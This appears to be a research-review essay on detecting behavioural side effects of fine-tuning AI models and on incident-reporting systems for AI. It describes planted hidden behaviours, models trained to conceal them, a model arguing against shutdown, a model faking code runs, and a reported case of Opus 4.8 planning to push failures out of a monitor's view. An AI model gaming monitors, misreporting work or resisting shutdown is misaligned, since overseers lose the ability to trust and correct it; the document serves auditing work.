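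A difference in behavior isn't always a bug. The rules of C leave some choices to the compiler, so two correct compilers can produce different results from the same program. Many differences between an old and a new version of a program are intentional, because people edit programs to change what they do. According to *An Approach and Benchmark to Detect Behavioral Changes of Commits* (2019), one tool for comparing versions found 36 differences across 54 pairs of versions of Joda Time, a date-handling program. Its developers could establish that only one of the 36 was a fault. Programmers who already have a backlog don't welcome long lists of differences, and McKeeman quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that you cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time.

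In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) used a language model to judge whether each difference fit the programmer's description of the edit. One edit to the mathematics library SciPy was only supposed to let a function accept more types of data, but it also changed the function's answer for the same numbers from 2.36 to 2.53. The tool found 19 bugs in four Python projects that the projects' own tests had missed. When it labelled a difference unintended, it was right 58% of the time, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences. This accuracy is enough to shorten the list, but somebody still has to read what remains.

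### Comparing a base model with its fine-tune

Differential testing suits fine-tuning well because a developer can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question under identical conditions. Drug safety monitoring can't make the equivalent comparison, since no patient can be observed with and without a drug at the same time.

The comparison also makes judging easier. If a fine-tune recommends higher painkiller doses than its base model, a judge can notice the difference without knowing the right dose. A doctor can then decide which model is right.

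The main complication is randomness, which makes nearly every pair of answers differ somehow. The developer has to find differences that recur across many answers and show that they aren't flukes. Pope and colleagues, whose criticism of fixed benchmarks came up earlier, built a system for this. Pope and colleagues work through these steps:

1. They sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects.
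2. Both models answer every prompt, and the researchers set some of the prompts aside for later.
3. For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5) reads about 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in at most 100 words or so.
4. A cheaper model reads that description along with one answer to a prompt from the set-aside pile. The researchers hide which model wrote the answer. The cheaper model scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first model rather than the second. It does this for between 80 and 400 answers per description.
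5. A description passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after false-discovery-rate control at 5% across all the descriptions.
6. GPT-5 reads the descriptions that passed and summarises the themes that keep coming up.

The blinded test in step 4 is the main safeguard against invented differences. A language model asked for a difference will always write something, but an invented difference won't help anyone sort new answers by model. A description can still pass when only part of it is right. If it reads "warmer and less accurate" and only the warmth is real, the warmth may be enough to tell the models apart.

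Each description costs about 9 cents to write and test. The researchers' three prompt collections contain 200 groups in total, so comparing two models on every group costs about $18, plus the cost of generating the answers.

### Could it find a planted personality?

Pope and colleagues first tested the system on differences they had created themselves. They took a small Gemini model and instructed a second copy to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist, a Buddhist or somebody who wants power. They used 36 personas and ran the whole search four times for each. The prompts came in 36 groups, one about each persona's subject, and the researchers counted only the 35 groups that weren't about the persona being tested.

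For example, one question was whether the models would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary copy cited current science. The copy instructed to answer as a Hindu brought up the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5 wrote that this copy answered "through a Hindu-dharma lens", although the question wasn't about religion.

On average, 65% of the groups of prompts in a run produced a description that matched the planted persona. Nearly all the other groups also produced a description that passed the blinded test, but it named something vaguer or merely related. Every run had at least one match, but this is weaker evidence because each run had about 35 chances to produce one. If the model judging the matches had a false-positive rate of just 5%, 83% of runs would contain at least one false match.

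Some personas were much harder to find than others. The wish to influence the world turned up in 88% of the groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to play the latter role, so there was little to find. Finding support for gun rights (46%) and atheism (48%) seemed to require prompts that touched on those subjects.

The researchers created all of these personas with an instruction, not by training. An instruction to answer every question as a Hindu affects far more answers than most accidental shifts would, so the 65% is probably close to a best case.

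### Three real changes

They then compared three pairs of models that differed because somebody had modified one of them for a purpose. The table shows how many groups of prompts led to a description that passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups) |
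|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | Under 1 |

Reasoning distillation trains one model on the written-out reasoning of another. After a small Llama model was trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's output, it reasoned step by step more often, as expected. It also became more likely to reject harm and support human supervision, an improvement that the training did not target. The original model sometimes entertained secrecy or seeking power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the Llama model picked up the effects of DeepSeek's own training in good behaviour along with its reasoning.

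Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model by directly altering a few of its weights. The researchers made ten edits to a Llama model, one of which taught it that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Afterwards the model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it often described entertainers as political figures. It also became more likely to justify harm or deception.

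A conventional test uses the same personality statements but checks only how likely a model is to answer "yes" or "no". The edited model's results on that test hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence for open-ended search, because both tests used the same statements and only the open-ended one found the shift. A sensible trait panel also wouldn't include a tendency to turn actors into Soviet politicians.

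Unlearning tries to make a model forget something, in this case Harry Potter. The modified model left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong, but the effect was mild. The 135 groups of prompts about personality and values produced no description that passed. This suggests that the system doesn't invent differences, but a developer who had used only those prompts would have concluded that nothing had changed.

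The results also depend on which model does the blinded scoring. When Pope and colleagues tried two other models as the scorer, the average number of knowledge-editing descriptions that passed fell from 29 per collection of prompts to 14 with one and 17 with the other. The scorer changed the count even though the models being compared stayed the same, so a count of differences can't be used to measure how much a model has changed.

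### A shift that nobody's prompts brought out

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two similar methods on 1,000 real chatbot prompts. One method has a language model describe the differences between paired answers and groups similar descriptions. The other passes both sets of answers through a third model and identifies which of that model's internal features respond more often to one set.

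Both methods found changes that Google hadn't documented when they were used to compare two versions of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which nobody had altered for the experiment. For example, the researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods did worse on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Both correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. When the researchers checked, they found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those.

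### Looking inside the two models

One way around this problem is to compare the models' internal activity, since a change might show up there before it affects an answer. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, do this without needing the fine-tuning data. They run both models on the same set of about 200 million pieces of general text and record the activity in one layer of each. A separate network, called a crosscoder, breaks this activity into roughly 100,000 features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, such as religious writing. The researchers then identify which features became stronger or weaker in the fine-tuned model, and a language model describes them.

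The accuracy of "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract measures how well the method's labels matched the subjects in which models' scores had fallen on a standard multiple-choice exam. It isn't the share of side effects that the method finds. The figure comes from the first of three scenarios, in which the researchers made models forget knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This also damaged the models' knowledge of related subjects. Random guessing got 47%, so the method clearly works for this purpose. But it was predicting lost knowledge, not changes in traits, and its labels were checked against a fixed list of exam subjects.

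The second scenario was closer to a trait shift. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on insecure code, as in the emergent misalignment experiment. Another language model picked out the features that matched known harmful prompts and answers, and the researchers checked how many of these had grown stronger. The accuracy was 68% according to the paper's results section, but 50% according to its introduction.

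Even the 68% is hard to interpret. The paper reports that all of the method's flags were correct and that its accuracy equaled the share of real effects it caught. Both can be true only if every case in the test was a real effect, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

In the third scenario, fine-tuning on data that looked harmless made a model more willing to follow harmful instructions. With ordinary instruction-following data, the method scored 93%, while GPT-4o scored 94% by guessing from the kind of training involved, without looking inside the model. With ten examples that taught the model absolute obedience, the method scored 82% and GPT-4o scored 37%.

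In a follow-up paper, *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning is narrow, because few features change. Their improved version isolated the planted change in ten test models but did no better than methods that don't use such features. Looking inside a model is promising, but there is little evidence so far that it finds unlisted trait shifts more reliably than reading the model's answers.

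### How often do auditing agents succeed?

An AI agent can also investigate a model the way a human tester would, by following up on anything odd. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, four for each of 14 behaviours, and planted one behaviour in each version. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

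Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from fictional documents about a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and then made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent had 16 tries at each model with each set of tools:

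| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the tool had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

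The three best tools all use a helper model to write varied prompts, and none examines the target's internals. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of the plain-text tool, the agent never used it.

The agent found the favouritism towards Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that makes the model write the user's messages. It rarely found the behaviour with chat alone. When the model wrote these messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

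Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded in 87% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. A developer whose model changed by accident during fine-tuning doesn't know which group the model most resembles.

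Sometimes the agents had the evidence but misread it. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcripts described this directly, but the agents attributed it to flattery.

A developer checking a fine-tune would have a harder job in one respect, because they wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. The agent in this experiment had that information, and it wasn't penalized for its nine other guesses. If it had to make ten guesses about an unchanged model, all ten would be wrong. However, a developer would have the original model for comparison, which the agent didn't. The agent was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

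### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

Some shifts appear only in situations that testers are unlikely to create. The insecure-code model, for example, misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shifts by training the model a little more.

The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to start showing it everywhere. The auditor does the same to a control model and compares:

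recovery = score after training some of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

The useful share of weights to leave changeable was usually between 3% and 25%. If all of them can change, both models learn the behaviour and the auditor can't tell them apart. Neither model learns it if too few can change.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to behave badly only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored obvious dangers to the user, and another argued against being shut down. Ten attempts to elicit the behaviour without the trigger failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls.

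The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. None of the researchers' test prompts produced this behaviour, although an earlier, much larger search had found prompts that did. After training on 5% of the weights, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour, but 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found.

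For a fine-tune, the base model is the natural control. The researchers tried this comparison on seven of the AuditBench models, and it worked even though their examples only resembled the planted behaviour. For example, for a model that was sceptical of AI laws, they used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. But they chose those seven models partly because the planted behaviour was clear in them, and they didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

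It can therefore supplement a trait panel but not replace it, because the auditor still has to guess the behaviour, though no longer the situation in which it appears. An auditor who never suspected the Qwen model of faking its code runs would have had no reason to write examples of that behaviour.

### How much of the fixed list is left?

Unlike a trait panel, a search like Pope and colleagues' sets only the prompts in advance, not the traits. This is an improvement, as the Albanian politics example showed. But the search can find only shifts that appear in responses to its prompts, and the number of prompts will always be limited.

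An open-ended search can miss shifts that appear only in longer conversations. Pope and colleagues cut every answer off at 112 word-pieces, or roughly 80 words, and asked only one question per conversation, so their system couldn't have detected a model becoming more excitable over 20 messages. A developer can fix that by running longer conversations, but choosing which subjects to cover is harder. A hospital would do better to test with real questions from patients than with unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, just as McKeeman's team got better results with realistic programs than with random characters.

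A search of this kind finds differences that are common in at least some group of prompts, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose a fine-tune gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers to some group of prompts and the base model never does. The describing model reads 20 of the fine-tune's answers, so it has only an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Even if it saw one and described it, a blinded test with 200 of the fine-tune's answers would include only about two dangerous ones, too few for the description to pass. For rare differences, a developer still needs the large samples and forecasting methods from the previous section.

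The describing model can also miss a difference that is present in the answers it is given. It writes one short description per group, so a large change can keep a small one from being mentioned. Pope and colleagues also instructed it to focus on the content of the answers, not their style, which makes sense for most purposes but could hide a change in tone. In another of Kempf and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning had cut a model's answers to about a seventh of their former length, and only one of the two methods reported the change. Pope and colleagues' system has an option that helps a little by listing the themes that earlier descriptions covered and instructing the model to describe something different.

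Planted behaviours may also be an unfair test. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training on a single behaviour tends to leave a clear trace inside the model. Planted bugs raise a similar doubt in mutation testing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted behaviour is still about as capable as the original, since a damaged model reveals little about ordinary ones. This check would remove one source of misleading results, but it wouldn't make the planted change as diffuse as an accidental one.

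*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, to try to avoid the need for well-chosen prompts. The same doubt applies here, because the add-on is trained on models with known planted behaviours and may do worse on kinds of change that nobody has planted.

In natural cases such as the Gemini tables and the edited Llama model, open-ended search found changes nobody had listed. The share it found is unknown, because nobody knows how many changes there were. Kempf and colleagues say this about their own evaluation, and Ye and colleagues consider the range of possible side effects too large to check.

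Ye and colleagues' everyday-looking datasets could be a harder test than any of these. Researchers could fine-tune models on them, run an open-ended search without naming the eight behaviours, and count how many of the known effects it found. This would better indicate how well the search finds accidental shifts than a test on a model instructed to act like a narcissist.

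## What would a side-effect reporting system for AI models need?

An open-ended search can find only what its prompts bring out. Users of a popular model write far more varied prompts than any tester, and they notice unexpected behavior. Within days of the GPT-4o update in April 2025, people complained online about the model's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Those complaints spread because the flattery was funny, easy to screenshot and common to every user. Complaints about a duller change, or one that affected only a few thousand people, might never have reached anyone who could fix it. Drug regulators give patients and doctors a place to report such observations, and several researchers want the same for AI.

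### From single complaints to a pattern

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system would work. People who use a particular AI product, or are affected by it, report experiences that seem wrong to them. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the product behaves, and acts if a pattern reaches an agreed level.

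The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency. Developers know exactly when they changed the model and can change it back, but they can also ignore or bury the results. Outsiders can go to the press or to court, but they see little beyond the reports. A hospital is somewhere in between. The paper gives the example of a hospital system that collects doctors' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. If the comments show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its doctors and press the supplier for a fix.

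The designers also have to decide whether to accept reports from users' families, whether a report can describe several weeks of conversation or only one answer, and whether to publish running totals. Publishing totals might encourage reports from people who had thought they were alone, but it might also lead them to report whatever is already at the top of the list.

This proposal differs from most existing collections because it combines the reports. The public AI Incident Database mostly records news events involving any AI system, so it can't show much about how one model behaves. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing those complaints together, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. By contrast, American officials search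 the vaccine reporting system, VAERS, for unusually frequent events.

Social media does some of this combining by accident. OpenAI could see from likes and reposts that many people had the same complaint about GPT-4o. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine and newspaper articles, but not to a rollback. One reason is that the problem was harder to fix. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect another is that Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which are easier to treat as exceptions.

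The researchers know of no widely used system that fully meets their description. They expect problems with organised campaigns of false reports, people not knowing that they can report, and funding. Charities have funded many outside audits of this kind, and several of those projects have since disappeared.

### Betting on the next complaint

An earlier paper by an overlapping team supplies a statistical test. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, wanted to detect groups of people whom a system harms more than others, using only reports from those who chose to complain. For each group, the test compares two shares:

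- the group's share of everyone who uses the system
- the group's share of the reports

The administrator chooses a factor, β, and the test checks whether the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users.

Reports arrive one at a time and the administrator wants to check after each, which would normally produce too many false alarms. The paper's preferred solution works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with one imaginary dollar per group and bets that the next report will come from that group. After each report, the money changes like this:

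new money = old money × [1 + λ × (hit − β × group's share of users)]

Here "hit" is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. Suppose young men are 10% of vaccinated people, β is 2 and λ is 0.5. A report from a young man multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If young men send 20% of the reports, the money stays level on average. If they send half, it grows by about 26% with every two reports.

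A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning one dollar into 290 dollars. If each of 29 groups has an alarm set at 290 dollars, the chance that any of them ever goes off falsely is at most 10%, however often the administrator checks. In this example, the money would pass 290 dollars after about 50 reports. The real test also adjusts λ as reports arrive.

The researchers tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise this risk mainly in young men. With 29 groups by age and sex, the betting test would have raised the alarm at these points:

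| β | Men aged 18–29 | Men aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

That is quick, and possibly quicker than what happened in practice, since the studies that identified young men as the main group at risk came later and used more data. But the researchers had already picked out the reports that mentioned myocarditis, so their test found who was at risk from a side effect that doctors had begun to suspect.

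The second, harder trial used data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Journalists had already shown that lenders refused some racial groups more often than others with similar finances. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. The betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag its first group with β at 1.2, and between 4,600 and 16,400 with β at 1.8. When people with poor finances complained most, the test flagged a group sooner, but that group had usually suffered less unfair treatment.

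To draw conclusions about real harm, the administrator has to make an assumption about how readily different groups report it. If no group reports its harms more than b times as readily as the average person, a group flagged by the test suffers harm at a rate at least β ÷ b times the average, or 1.4 times when β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. The administrator also has to know each group's share of the users. The mathematics treats reports as independent of each other, which they aren't when people copy a complaint they have read.

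As it stands, this test would miss a model that became more flattering to everybody, because complaints would rise in every group and each group's share of them would stay the same. But the mathematics doesn't require the groups to be groups of people. A developer could use "conversations with the new version" as the group, as long as the old version was still running for other users.

### What the law makes companies report

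*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments set up reporting of "adverse events" for AI, citing drugs, vaccines and aviation as models. It argued that this would let regulators learn about harms without listing them in advance. It recommended requiring developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily.

They also advised starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because some systems that accept everything have been overwhelmed by trivial reports. That is sensible for an agency with a small staff, but it gives up much of the benefit of not listing harms in advance. They suggested that the agency regularly review submissions and widen the criteria as it learns, but if it tells people to report only certain harms, it will receive few reports of anything else to learn from.

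California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and the law is now in force. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can use the office's confidential portal to report only the same kind of incident. A model that has started flattering users doesn't qualify, and a company that supplies a hospital with a small fine-tuned model has no duty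 to report anything.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't apply even to an event as dramatic as OpenAI's models hacking another company. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, California still has to decide how to sort incoming incident reports. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Annual publication is too slow to catch a problem in a model that its developer replaces every few months.

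On 18 November 2026, the California governor's office published recommendations for wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) doesn't mention changes in a model's character.

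The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them was due to begin a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and must also monitor the news, research papers and incident databases. They must tell the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and give a root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

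On paper, this is the closest of these rules to drug monitoring because it combines a channel for users with a duty to look for the cause. But a serious incident under the Act means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a company could receive a thousand complaints that its model had become colder without having to report any of them.

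### What developers collect themselves

Developers' own channels are better at recording changes in a model's character. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic collected comments from staff and some outside customers who had used it. Besides the advice to go to bed, Anthropic lists mild sycophancy, argumentative overconfidence about facts, stopping work to ask unnecessary questions, and a bad tone when refusing. Users of earlier versions from the same training process complained of a colder tone and too much hedging. None of these problems injured anybody, and no law would have required Anthropic to record them.

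Anthropic also notes that some of these comments didn't match its measurements of similar behaviour. It doesn't identify the mismatches or give the number of complaints, the number of users, or figures for the previous model. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether three users in ten reported mild sycophancy or three in ten thousand. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users because most of them know what sycophancy is and want to find it.

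Anthropic also uses software that scans most of its internal traffic with the model, including test sessions, for worrying behaviour. The software flagged Opus 4.8 for resending requests after an error message, against its instructions. In another case, a second model was checking whether Opus 4.8 had finished a task, but could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough successful output to push the earlier failures out of view.

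Few users would have noticed that, so monitoring can reveal things that complaints never will. But the findings Anthropic describes all involve breaking rules or getting round restrictions, while the complaints about tone came from people.

### What has to be in a report

Suppose a teacher writes to a chatbot company, "It used to tell me when a lesson plan was weak, but now it praises everything I send."

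If the company's form offers only "harmful", "false", "offensive" and "other", the teacher will choose "other" and the observation will be lost among unrelated reports. The company should keep the teacher's own words and sort them afterwards, as drug monitoring centres do. A language model can do most of the sorting. When twenty messages resemble each other but fit no existing category, somebody can add a category and reread old messages to see when the complaint began.

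The teacher probably knows the product's name but not which version of the model answered, because the name can stay the same through several updates. The company's software should automatically attach the version to the report, along with the standing instructions, whether the model could use its memory of earlier chats, and whether it reasoned before answering. The shift Kaplan found appeared only with reasoning off, so an investigator who didn't know that setting could test the model with the wrong one.

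The company also needs to know how many conversations each version has had, preferably broken down by language and subject. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe research which found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and companionship grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers couldn't say how common such use was, because only OpenAI had the usage figures. Drug regulators have the same problem with VigiBase. An AI developer has these conversation counts in its logs and only has to keep them with the complaints.

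Then someone has to check whether the teacher is right, which requires a working copy of the old version. An investigator can give the lesson plan to both versions a hundred times each and have a judge compare the answers blind. If the new version praises the plan no more than the old one does, the teacher may have written a better plan.

These measures won't help unless someone is required to carry them out. Investigation is expensive, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the US system for compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. A company also has little reason to look hard for a shift that its customers enjoy. A reasonable rule would require the company to respond in writing, by a deadline, to any cluster of complaints above a certain size, and would let an outside reviewer see the reports, usage figures and test results.

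### Forty complaints against ten

In an invented example, 10 users complained about flattery in the 2 million conversations before a company updated its model, and 40 complained in the 2 million after the update.

The rate has risen fourfold, from 5 complaints per million conversations to 20. Each period had the same number of conversations, so if nothing had changed, each of the 50 complaints would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance that 40 or more would then fall after the update is about 1 in 84,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 2 to 8. These calculations assume that 50 different people complained independently. If only three users had sent the 40 later complaints, those complaints would be much weaker evidence of a change.

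Chance is therefore a poor explanation. But the calculation shows only that complaints became more common, and complaints depend on both the model and the people using it. Suppose that a newspaper ran a story about flattering chatbots in the week of the update. These are some of the things that could have happened:

| | Conversations with excessive flattery | Share that users report | Complaints |
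|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| After: the model became more flattering | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| After: the story made people complain more | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| After: the model became more flattering and people enjoyed it | 8,000 | 0.125% | 10 |

The second and third rows produce identical complaints, so no statistical test on the complaints can separate them. A larger service that got 400 complaints against 100 would have the same problem. Under the β ÷ b rule, too, a fourfold rise in complaints is no evidence of a change in the model if people might have become four times as ready to complain.

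The last row may be the most worrying, because the model changed just as much but the number of complaints stayed the same. Patients rarely like a drug's side effects, but users commonly like flattery, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o suggested.

The company can settle the question by looking at conversations instead of complaints. It takes 10,000 user messages from before the update, has both versions answer them, and asks a judge to count the excessively flattering answers. The old version should give about 10. The new one should also give about 10 if the model hasn't changed, and about 40 if it has. At a cent per answer, this costs $200, and neither the newspaper nor the users' enjoyment can affect the result.

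Complaints are worth collecting because the judge needs to be told what to count. Nobody would pay for 20,000 answers to check whether a model had started telling people to go to bed unless someone had reported it. Complaints can reveal that a trait exists, even though they are bad for measuring it, so even three or four similar ones that nobody can explain may justify a test.

### Easier than drugs, and harder

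Settling the dispute over rofecoxib took years and thousands of new patients, but a model's developer can rerun last week's conversations in an afternoon. The developer can also withdraw a faulty update quickly, as the one-day rollback of GPT-4o showed.

In other respects, models are harder to monitor than drugs. Patients start a new drug one by one over several years, while others with the same illness keep taking the old one, so there is usually somebody to compare them with. A developer often moves all its users to a new model in the same week, leaving no such comparison group. If complaints then rise, the cause could be the update, but it could also be the news, the start of the school year or the arrival of a million new customers from a rival that collapsed. Levothyrox was unusual among drugs because nearly all the patients switched together, which is partly why people still argue about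 it.

Model versions also change quickly. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so reports from 2005 and 2025 can count towards the same signal. With models, the count for a rare problem may have to start again every couple of months. An administrator could combine reports on several related versions, but would then struggle to tell which update caused the problem.

Slow effects are especially hard to reproduce. The people on Reddit described delusions that had built up over weeks, in some cases starting before the late-April update. Replaying a single message won't recreate that, because each of the user's messages responded to what the model had said before.

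Developers can't monitor many fine-tunes of their models, because anyone can download an openly available model, fine-tune it and run it on their own computers. The original developer never sees the conversations and may not know that the fine-tune exists. The hospital running it has the logs but few users. If its assistant has 300 conversations a day and people complain at the example's rate of 20 per million conversations, the hospital will receive about two complaints a year. Hospitals with the same fine-tune could pool their reports, as countries do in VigiBase, but only if each hospital records its version in a way that others can match.

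### Giving the new version to a few people first

A developer can avoid some of these problems by releasing the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users while the rest keep the old one. Both groups see the same news and have the same school holidays, so a scare about flattery should increase complaints equally in both, as long as people don't know which version they have.

This also makes the betting test usable. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and gives 5% of its users the new version, which draws 20 flattery complaints per million conversations, compared with 5 for the old one. The new version would then produce about 17% of the complaints, rather than the 5% expected if both versions were equally flattering. With β and λ both set to 1, each complaint about the new version multiplies the developer's imaginary dollar by 1.95, and each complaint about the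 old one multiplies it by 0.95. An alarm set at 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, and in this example it would typically go off after about 41 complaints, in less than a day. Watching 60 kinds of complaint at once raises the threshold to 1,200 dollars, but the alarm would still typically go off within about two days, before 95% of users had ever used the new version.

With 100,000 conversations a day, the first alarm would take more than two months. Most developers won't hold back an update for that long, and if they did, they might have the next one ready before learning anything about this one. Increasing the share of users who get the update to half would shorten the wait but expose many more people to whatever is wrong with it.

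Staged release won't help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it relied on approval clicks in its A/B test of GPT-4o. A better trial would have had people read a random sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which was which, and write down any differences they saw. The first users also shouldn't all be volunteers, because people who sign up to try new versions tend to be enthusiasts, and the patients most at risk from a flattering medical assistant are probably not among them.

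A hospital with 300 conversations a day is too small for any of this, but it can compare the two versions without relying on complaints. It can send each patient's question to both versions, show the patient only the old version's answer, and keep the other for comparison. That gives about 9,000 pairs a month. If excessive flattery rose from 0.1% of answers to 0.4%, as in the example, the hospital would have about 9 cases from the old version and 36 from the new before any patient had seen the new version's answers. It would not learn how patients respond to the new version over several weeks, because patients never reply to that version's answers.
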